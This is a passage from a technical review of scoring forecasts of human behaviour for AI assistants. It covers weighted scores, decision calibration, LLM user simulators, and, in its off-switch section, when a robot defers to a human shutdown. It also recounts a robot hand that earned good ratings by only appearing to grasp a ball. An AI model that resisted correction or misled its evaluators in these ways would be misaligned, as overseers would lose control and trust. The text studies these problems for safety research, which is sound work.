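A developer worried about missed objections might score a model only on the cases where the supervisor objected. A model that always predicts an objection with certainty would then get a perfect score. But an assistant using that model would always ask, for a loss of 1 per case, which is worse than using either M or N. Even the true rates would score poorly, because they gave the objections an average probability of only 7.2%.

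*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how strongly this selection can distort a ranking. In its simulation, part of each outcome is knowable in advance and the rest is random. A perfect forecaster uses the knowable part correctly. An "extremist" uses it too, but adds 2.5 times the outcomes' standard deviation to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes | Weighted log score |
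|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Base rate | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist ranks first if the reviewers look only at the cases with the highest outcomes. The score in the last column also emphasizes high outcomes, but it is proper, and the extremist ranks last again. The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When enough of the outcome is predictable, the perfect forecaster ranks first even on the selected cases.

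People choose which forecasts to evaluate based on the outcome, without planning to. In an example from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), people ask whether a forecast was good only after a shop sells out of strawberries by midday. Reviews of an assistant have the same bias when they start from complaints.

Counting each objection more heavily is a milder form of the same mistake. If the true objection rate is *q* and the developer multiplies the score by *w* whenever the supervisor objects, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer *q* but

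$$p^{*}=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

With *w* = 20, to reflect the harm of an unwanted action, the forecasts that score best are 17% for routine cases and 63% for sensitive ones. Both exceed the assistant's 5% threshold, so it asks every time. This counts the harm twice, first in the score and again in the assistant's decision rule.

The developer can safely select cases by something known before the supervisor responds, including the forecast itself. For example, they could review every case with a forecast above 3%, whether or not the supervisor objected.

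### Weighted scores for quantities

An assistant may also need to forecast a quantity, such as how many minutes a supervisor will take to answer. If a delay matters only once it exceeds 30 minutes, the developer can use a threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(x)\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx$$

The weight *w*(*x*) here is 0 below 30 minutes and 1 above. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, prove that the weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after both the forecast and the outcome are transformed. Here, the transformation raises every time under 30 minutes to 30. If the forecast is 5 minutes and the answer takes 20, both become 30 and the penalty is zero. If the answer takes 50 minutes, the penalty is 20 instead of the unweighted 45.

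The method also extends to the energy and variogram scores, so a developer can emphasize combinations of events. The case study is flooding, which can follow several days of rain even when no single day's rain is extreme. Similarly, several short delays in a row could make an assistant miss a deadline.

Weighting a score toward a region doesn't always test what the planner needs to know about that region. For the robot that wanted to put down a box within 30 cm of the pillar's center, the two-peaked model was better than the broad curve, which wrongly showed people walking there. But even with all the weight on that space, the threshold-weighted CRPS gives the broad curve a better score (an excess of 0.003, against 0.038 for the two-peaked model). This is because the score depends on how much probability a model puts to the left of each point, and the two-peaked model puts 85% there instead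 of 60%.

A censored log score, shown in the last column of the simulation table, suits this decision better. If the outcome falls in the chosen region, the score uses the model's density at that outcome. Otherwise, it uses only the total probability the model gave to outcomes outside the region. Since nobody walks near the pillar, the two-peaked model scores almost 0 and the broad curve scores 0.27.

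Weighting a score doesn't make up for a lack of data. In tests between a correct forecast and one with heavier tails, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary log score often detected the difference at least as reliably as the weighted scores. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their log scores on all the data. Weighted scores are more useful when both forecasts are wrong and the developer has to choose which errors to accept.

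Even a weighted score may be uninformative about the most extreme events. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They describe two distributions of water levels that both have a median of 1 m, but the level exceeded once in a hundred years is 99 m under one and 138 m under the other. Likewise, a good average score on supervisors' ordinary delays is weak evidence that a model correctly estimates the chance that nobody answers for a week.

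### Decision calibration

An assistant should also know how much loss its choices will cause. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call a forecast decision-calibrated for a set of loss tables if the average loss calculated from the forecast equals the actual average loss. This must hold for every table in the set, paired with every decision rule that would be optimal under any table in the set with the same available actions.

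| Human model | Cost the assistant expects | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| N | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Base rate (4.5% for every case) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

M greatly underestimates the cost of acting. N leads to the right choices but overestimates their cost, so a developer relying on its estimate might wrongly decide that the assistant isn't worth using. The base-rate model estimates the cost of its choices exactly, but its prediction of 4.5% is always below the threshold for asking, so the assistant never asks and the actual cost is the same as with M.

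Decision calibration guarantees that the assistant can't do better by keeping the same forecasts and applying a rule meant for another cost table in the set. The base-rate model passes this test even though it doesn't distinguish routine cases from sensitive ones, so a developer needs to look at the true cost as well as the gap between the two columns.

For a yes-or-no event, decision calibration for every possible threshold is the same as ordinary calibration. With more outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and the full requirement soon becomes impractical because checking what happened after every possible list takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues limit the requirement to decision makers with a fixed number of actions and give a recalibration method that needs far less data. In their tests on images of skin lesions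 and everyday objects, this method led to better decisions than existing ones.

They also find that a more common check, which tests only the probability of the most likely outcome, is enough for someone who either names that outcome or declines to answer, if all wrong answers are equally bad. This doesn't describe an assistant for which a rejection is much worse than a request for edits.

If the developer doesn't know who will use the forecasts, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) offers a worst-case measure. It is the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts without recalibrating them first.

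### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Instead of only testing forecasts by their consequences, a developer can train on them. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, combine the energy score with the cost of the action that the forecast leads to:

$$\text{Loss}=(1-w)\,\text{ES}(F,y)+w\,c\big(a^{*}(F),y\big)$$

Here *a**(*F*) is the best action if the forecast *F* is right, and *c* is its cost once the outcome *y* is known. This cost is a proper score, since no forecast can lead to a lower average cost than the true distribution. But it isn't strictly proper, because many wrong forecasts lead to the same action as the true distribution. The energy score is included to keep the rest of the forecast realistic.

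In an artificial test, the true distribution had two separate peaks whose weights varied from case to case, and only outcomes at the right-hand peak were harmful. A model trained on the energy score alone gave the harmful peak too little probability. Giving the decision loss more weight raised that peak's average probability towards the true 40% and improved the actions. Without the energy score, the actions were still good but the predicted distribution was very inaccurate.

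They also tried two weather problems. In the first, a wind farm has to promise an amount of power six hours ahead, and turbines shut down in very strong wind, which occurs about 5% of the time. With *w* = 0.9, the cost fell by 11% and the energy score improved by 12% in strong wind, but forecasts got slightly worse in the range where turbines run at full power. The average cost over all conditions hardly changed. In the second problem, deciding how much to protect crops from frost, costs also stayed mostly flat, although the model estimated them more accurately. Frost occurred in about a quarter of cases, so ordinary training already had plenty of examples.

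The method would need changes for the ask-or-act problem. It measures how a small change in the forecast shifts the best action, but raising M's 4% to 4.1% doesn't shift it at all. Raeth and Ludwig's decision makers choose from a continuous range, such as how much power to promise, and even there the training signal disappears when the best choice is at either end of the range. Asking and acting are both ends of this kind, so a developer would have to replace the sharp threshold between them with a gradual one during training.

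### The off-switch game

So far, the supervisor's answer has always been right. When supervisors make mistakes, the value of asking them depends on how often and in which direction they err. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth *U* to the person. The robot doesn't know *U*, and switching off is worth 0. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, the advantage of letting the person decide is

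$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

A person who allows exactly the actions that are good for them can only help, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, Δ is positive.

Suppose the action is worth 5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. The value of asking depends on the robot's human model:

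| Human model | Allows a good action | Allows a harmful action | Value of asking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 4 | Ask |
| Errs 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | Ask |
| Errs 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | Act |
| Allows everything | 100% | 100% | 2 | Either |
| Allows 80%, good or bad | 80% | 80% | 1.6 | Act |

If both kinds of error are equally likely, asking is worthwhile as long as the person errs less than a third of the time. The average error rate is enough to make this choice only if the robot can't tell people apart. Suppose half of supervisors never err and half err 50% of the time. Asking all of them is worth 2.5 on average. If the robot could recognize the two groups, asking only the supervisors who never err would raise the average to 3.

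The robot can't tell in advance whether its action is good, so the first and last models in the table both forecast an 80% chance of approval each time, and any score computed from approvals alone will be the same for both. Yet if the person never errs, a robot using the last model acts without asking and gets 2 instead of 4. Similarly, a coding agent's requests could have a very high approval rate because people review them carefully and most of the actions are sound, or because people approve everything.

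The developer can tell the models apart by scoring approvals together with how good the actions were. If the person never errs, the joint log score is 0.72 bits for the correct model and 1.44 bits for the one that always predicts 80%. This takes extra work because someone also has to judge the blocked actions, which were never carried out.

For people who err less when more is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of asking becomes

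$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The slope π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow a slightly better action. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices track the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the overruling were random. The paper's example of a case where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and a toddler who presses an off switch is unlikely to have a good reason.

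An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one asks so often that it is of little use. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, which is what proper scores reward. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several other kinds of imperfect human choice and finds that the robot must still be uncertain to leave its off switch alone.

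A robot's decision to skip its supervisor also depends on how well it judges its own action. In the table, a robot that expects the person to err 40% of the time acts without asking, assuming an 80% chance that the action is good. If the chance is really 50%, acting is worth −2.5 on average, while asking this unreliable person is worth −0.5.

### What the evaluator saw

Some human errors are predictable because they come from what the person could see. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes they gave the hand a good rating because it appeared to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what the evaluator believes happened. If this model shows that the evaluator believed the hand was holding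 the ball, the system can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than to hovering nearby.

In their formal version, the evaluator cares about certain features of the behavior, each with its own value *R*, and the feedback on an observation *o* is

$$G(o)=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here ε_ω(*o*) is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature ω is present. The behavior's true value has the same form, with the real features in place of the believed ones. Given the beliefs and the feedback, the system can solve for the values.

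Sometimes a reviewer's ratings don't contain enough information to determine how much the reviewer values each feature. Suppose a reviewer cares about whether a program passes its tests and whether it is correct, and always believes that a program has both features or neither. A rating of 5 then shows that the two values add up to 5, but not how much a program that passes its tests and is still wrong would be worth. The developer could find out by showing the reviewer a program that clearly has only one of the features. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the reviewer's beliefs across all observations vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can occur.

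Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so the paper also works out when a richer model can be used in place of the evaluator's real one, and suggests building it from a large pretrained network. The work is theoretical and does not test whether such a network represents people's beliefs well enough.

A score based on ratings can also miss a model's errors about what evaluators believe. Suppose that in one model, evaluators like to see the hand near the ball, and in another, they mistake this for a grasp. With a single camera, both models predict the same ratings, so they get the same score. A second camera from the side would distinguish the models, because mistaken evaluators would stop approving. The developer could also ask evaluators what they think happened and score the model's forecast of their answers, though evaluators may disagree about what happened as much as they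 do about ratings.

### When the costs change

A score based on one decision measures exactly what the assistant needs now, but it can miss errors that will matter later. A third model for the ask-or-act problem predicts a 0% chance of an objection in routine cases and a 100% chance in sensitive ones. When the loss from asking is 1, this unrealistic model leads to the same actions as the true rates. The next table shows the average loss per case as the loss from asking changes, with the loss from an unwanted action still at 20.

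| Cost of asking | Threshold | True rates | M | N | 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If supervisors become busier and the penalty for asking them doubles, M becomes a better choice than N. The absurd model does well in some rows and badly in others, and a developer who had tested it only at a penalty of 1 would have had no warning. The log score would have ruled it out at the first objection in a routine case. Raeth and Ludwig face the same problem in training, because their method needs a separate model for each decision maker.

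An event can become more or less common while the relative seriousness of missing it and raising a false alarm stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore fixes the relative weight of these two errors and averages the score over how common the event might be. This suits an assistant that weighs the errors by a stable policy but whose users bring it new kinds of task.

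A general-purpose score is safer for a model that will serve several assistants, or one assistant for years. The developer should still check the model's cost over the range of thresholds that might apply before using it for a particular decision. N costs less than M when the cost of asking is between 0.8 and 1.6, and otherwise M does at least as well.

With enough data, the developer may not have to choose between M and N. Both separate routine cases from sensitive ones, so recalibrating either would give the true rates, which have the lowest loss in every row. Showing that the 8% rate is two standard errors above the 5% threshold takes about 330 sensitive cases, and someone has to establish whether the supervisor would have objected in each, including those where the assistant didn't ask.

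## How closely do language models that play users match the spread of real behavior?

The human models M and N output probabilities directly. A language model that plays the user only writes messages, so a developer has to either run it many times to see how its behavior is distributed or ask it for percentages. Researchers used both methods in 2025 and 2026 and found that simulated users are usually more polite and less varied than people. But a simulator that does well in one study can do badly in another, partly because the studies measure different things.

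### Predicting how a group will answer

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 language models predict the answers groups of people gave to multiple-choice questions. The questions come from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, gambles and moral dilemmas. The group is a dataset's whole population in 7,167 of the test cases and a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49, in another 6,343.

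The SimBench score uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\overline{\text{TVD}}(P,U)}\right),\qquad \text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert P_a-Q_a\rvert$$

*P* is the distribution of people's answers, *Q* is the model's prediction, and *U* gives every answer the same probability. The bar means an average over the dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0 on average.

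The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the real answers. Its average TVD was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Ten models, most of them small, scored below zero. The top models did best on opinion surveys and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and how funny a joke is.

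This score mostly rewards getting the common answers right, since ruling out an answer that 1% of people give adds only 0.01 to the TVD. It is also less reliable for small groups, and two of the datasets allow groups as small as ten people. If 5% of a population would say yes to a question, there is a 60% chance that nobody in a group of ten would. Predicting 0% then has a lower expected TVD than predicting the true 5%.

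A bigger limitation for user simulation is that Hu and colleagues asked the chatbot versions to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they instead used the same models' probabilities of picking each answer themselves, every model they checked did worse, and many scored far below zero. A model playing a user behaves according to the second set of probabilities, so it may almost never refuse a request, even if it correctly states that 40% of people would.

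### The right effect with too little spread

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how much to bid in an auction, with 11 language models in place of the human participants. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the humans and collected the same number of responses.

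The best models reproduced the effects found in people, such as ordering more stock when paying for it upfront, in most experiments. Qwen-72B, for example, did so in seven of the nine. But all 11 models differed greatly from people in their full distributions of responses, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For LLaMA-70B, one of the better models, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four of the experiments. In one stock-ordering task, people's orders covered a wide range, while four strong models kept choosing the same few numbers.

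Too little spread can make an effect easier to reproduce. Suppose people order 10 items on average in one condition and 9 in another, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. With 50 people per condition, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which is usually too small to count as significant. For a simulator with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference is 17 standard errors. The simulator easily passes a significance test, although its Wasserstein distance from people's orders is about 2.2 items, more than twice the size of the effect. A test for an effect therefore provides very little evidence about whether an assistant can plan around the simulated behavior.

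The models had more trouble when several simulated people had to learn from each other's actions. In a queueing experiment, some buyers know whether a product is good, and the others see only how long the wait is. A long wait suggests that informed buyers wanted the product, and a short one suggests that they didn't. No model reproduced both effects. Some of the strongest treated a long queue as a sign of good quality but did not treat a short one as a sign of poor quality. With some smaller models, the informed buyers often chose badly, so the queue carried little information.

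### Sorting conversations into clusters

Conversations are harder to compare than survey answers or order quantities. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They extracted the user's goal from each conversation, gave it to the simulator and let the simulator talk to an assistant.

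A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background, reacted to replies, and worded their messages. The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers and used these lists to group the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

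The study's main measures use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, the forward divergence, KL(*P*‖*Q*), is large when the simulator misses common human behavior. The backward divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), is large when the simulator does things that people rarely do. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) responds to both errors:

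$$\text{JS}=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\|M)$$

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*.

On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a JS of 0.246, HumanLM-opinion 0.247 and GPT-5.4 0.248. For comparison, Mehri and colleagues matched each real user with another who had a similar goal, and the JS between these two groups was 0.028. That is about what chance would produce, because two random sets of 5,000 conversations from the same population have an expected JS of about 0.025 with 500 clusters. The simulators were further from real users on writing. UserLM-8b came closest, with a JS of 0.411, but its developers had trained it on the collection that the test conversations came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.466.

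When Gemini played coding users, it reproduced behavior such as rejecting a solution or asking for another one. But it wrote short, businesslike messages too rarely, and it thanked and greeted the assistant too often.

Measuring JS on clusters of descriptions understates the gap between real and simulated users. A simple classifier distinguished the descriptions of real users from those of simulated users at least 90.9% of the time for every simulator. By a standard result in information theory, this means the JS between the unclustered descriptions is at least 0.39, well above the best coding result.

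The published KL values also seem to understate missed behavior. When KL and JS are computed from the same shares, the forward and backward KL must add up to at least four times the JS. For Gemini on coding, the published KL values add up to only about twice the JS. Mehri and colleagues smoothed the shares before computing KL, which keeps the values finite but appears to have removed much of the penalty for missing a behavior.

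The comparison also pools all users, so a simulator could match every cluster share and still be wrong about each kind of user.

### Comparing average habits

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent handles airline and retail requests. Three groups of participants worked through the same 165 tasks, and 31 language models also played the customers. The people and the models all dealt with the same agent.

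The User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. A fifth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's, and the sixth compares how often the agent succeeds. The behavior scores are built from measures such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a simulator's value is *m* and the human value is *h*, the score is

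$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The formula depends only on the ratio, so rates of 3% and 1% get the same score as rates of 60% and 20%. This score therefore gives rare habits more weight than the TVD does.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the simulators, at 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers tended to give more information at once than people did, and they criticized the agent less. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who tested it only on simulated customers could overestimate how well it works.

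But this index can miss a split between customers that matters to a planner. Suppose half of customers are polite in every message and half never are. A simulator that makes every customer polite half the time matches the average and gets a perfect 100 for politeness, even though no real customer behaves that way. This is the same mistake as forecasting "the middle" at the pillar.

### Nearly first and last

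HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people, came within 0.001 of the best JS on coding. But Zhou and colleagues gave it an index of 46.9, the lowest of all 31 simulators. It scored especially low on how it gave information, at 19.5 out of 100. The next table lists the seven simulators that appear in both studies. A lower JS is better, as is a higher index.

| Simulator | JS, coding | JS, writing | User-Sim Index |
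|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |
| Real people | 0.028 | 0.020 | 92.7 |

HumanLM-opinion is not the only simulator that ranks differently on coding and on the index. Across these seven simulators, the two rankings are closer to opposite than to identical, with a rank correlation of −0.68, though seven is too few to establish a pattern.

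The measures alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose half of users write 5-word messages and half write 45-word messages, so the average is 25 words. A simulator that always writes 25 words gets a Dice score of 100, but if short, medium and long messages form separate clusters, it shares no cluster with real users and its JS is as bad as possible. Another simulator writes 5 words half the time and 145 words the other half, so its average is 75 words and its Dice score is 50. But if 45 and 145 words both count as long, its JS is a perfect 0.

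The tasks differ too. In the coding study, a simulator received a summary of a real user's goal and could pursue it freely. In τ-bench, it had to play a particular customer and stick to details such as names and order numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded less often with the four simulators built specifically to imitate people than with real customers. They attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. HumanLM-opinion could therefore imitate the variety of coding users well but play an airline customer poorly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compute both measures on the same conversations.

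### A different kind of calibration error

Two of the τ-bench studies report an "expected calibration error", but it isn't the ECE that compares stated probabilities with outcomes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, define it as

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\big\lvert s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big\rvert$$

where *s_i* is how often the agent succeeds on tasks of difficulty *i*, and *w_i* is the share of human attempts at that difficulty. Zhou and colleagues adapted this measure for their index. No simulator states a probability here. The measure compares the agent's success rates with two groups of users.

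A simulator can have a low error without acting like a person. Suppose the agent always succeeds on one task and always fails on another with simulated users, while the results with real people are the opposite. The error is still zero if the two tasks are equally hard under the study's definition. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.081, the same as the human groups had when compared with one another, but its overall index was only 60.3.

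Seshadri and colleagues used the measure to test whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. For Americans who speak Standard American English, the error was 11.7 percentage points and the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the error was 20.3 points and the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time. Among people aged 18 to 34, the errors were 18.9 points for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

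Some of each error comes from chance. With 40 people making four attempts each, even a perfect simulator would have an expected error of about 4 or 5 points, so the smaller differences between countries may be due to chance. The researchers also sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the "0%" group probably includes some tasks the agent can sometimes complete. This makes simulation appear to underestimate success on the hardest tasks. But it doesn't obviously explain why the agent succeeded with only 39% of American participants on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

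Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who relied on simulation might spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle unclear or incomplete requests.

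### Why post-training may narrow behavior

A base language model learns to predict text from many writers. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved the SimBench score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at a normalized entropy of around 0.8, which is a split of about 76% to 24% on a question with two answers. The base model would typically do better at the pillar, where people split 60% to 40%.

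The mathematics of post-training offers an explanation. Pretraining minimizes the log score, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people write. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes a reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

$$q(x)\ \propto\ q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where *q*₀ is the base model, *r* is the reward for response *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model writes brusque and polite responses equally often, and polite ones get a reward that is higher by 0.2. If β is 0.1, their odds are multiplied by e², or 7.4, and the share of polite responses rises from 50% to 88%. Developers want this in an assistant. If the habit carries over when the model plays a user, its users will be too polite as well.

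Hu and colleagues also estimated how much this narrowing affects scores overall. Post-training raised scores by 4.7 points on average. They attribute a loss of 1.7 points to less varied predictions and a gain of 6.5 to everything else, such as a better understanding of instructions. Some of the difference could come from how they measured it, because they read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models for percentages.

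Mehri and colleagues compared actual conversations from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B. On writing tasks, the base version had a JS of 0.557 and the post-trained version had 0.609. This agrees with the explanation, but the comparison covers only one small model, and the improvement is small next to the remaining gap.

### Can developers restore the spread?

The easiest method is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to total 1. Suppose a simulator goes left at the pillar 90% of the time and the correct figure is 60%. A temperature of 5.4 lowers the 90% to 60%, but it also lowers a correct forecast of 99% for another action to 70%. Temperature also can't change which action is most likely.

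Zhang and colleagues report that adjusting the temperature and related settings made the models' responses more like people's, and did so more consistently than changing the prompt. With good settings, some small models matched larger ones. Developers who tune these settings should test them on other tasks, because the example above shows that a setting that helps with one decision can harm another.

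Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering improved the match in five of the nine experiments. This mainly moved the average response closer to the human average and did little to improve the spread. When a model justified making the same choice in every round, its responses tended to vary too little.

Instructions to act more like a person have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% seen in people, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In another test, Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced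 the calibration error for some of the groups with the largest gaps.

Developers can also train a model on human behavior. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. Such training minimizes the log score on people's individual choices. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, better than its base model (1.2) but worse than the ordinary chatbot version (16.6). According to Hu and colleagues, Centaur improved by keeping the base model's strength on questions that divide people, while the chatbot did better where people agree. A smaller model of the same kind, Minitaur, scored 14.5, so size doesn't explain Centaur's result.

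A model can have a good log score on individual choices and still forecast a group badly. Suppose each person makes 20 choices between A and B, and half of people always choose A while the rest always choose B. One model wrongly gives A a 90% chance on the first choice, then gives a 99% chance that each person will repeat their last choice. Its average log score is 0.10 bits per choice, where lower is better. Another model gives A and B 50% each on every choice, which is correct for the first choice but makes no use of the person's earlier choices after that, and it scores 1 bit. The first model is far better at predicting a person whose earlier choices are known, but much worse at predicting what a group of new people will do. SimBench tests only group prediction, so a low score there doesn't show that a model is bad at predicting people from their earlier choices.

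Another option is to mix simulators, as Mehri and colleagues did by picking one of two at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the coding JS to 0.226, from 0.246 for Gemini alone. An equal mixture's JS is never worse than the average of the two simulators' JS, and it improves most when they make different mistakes. But adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a better simulator that behaved similarly raised the JS from 0.297 to 0.346. Mixing can't supply behavior that neither simulator shows, and it doesn't make any single simulated user more realistic.

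### Newer models

These studies don't show that simulators become more realistic as language models improve. SimBench covers models released up to the spring of 2025, so its best score of 40.8 is not a limit on what current models can do. Scores rose steadily with size within most model families, which suggests that newer models would do better. However, giving models more time to reason made almost no difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

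The studies of conversations include newer models but rank them differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coding JS of the 24 simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested. On the User-Sim Index, it ranked 27th of 31 with a score of 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Claude Opus 4 also scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 59.2 compared to 66.0. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on the index among OpenAI's GPT models, but not reliably in other families.

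## Do human models with better scores produce better assistants?

The pillar examples show that a model with a better score can lead a robot to a worse action, but they don't show how often this happens with the models developers use. Only a few experiments have tested this. In these, human models with very poor scores produced bad assistants, but among reasonably good models, the one with the best score was not always the most useful.

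### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues made the fullest comparison. In their Minecraft assistance game, only the person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10^400 possible houses. The shared reward rises by a point for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by a point for each mistake.

The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The researchers made eight human models. They trained two without the recordings, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero to maximize points. They trained three to imitate the recorded people, one using the sessions without help, one using the sessions with help, and one using both. The last three, called piKL models, each combined one of the imitation models with a search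 for moves that earn points.

The table shows each model's cross-entropy, or average log score, on people's actions, and how much of a house the model finished when it built alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with help | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
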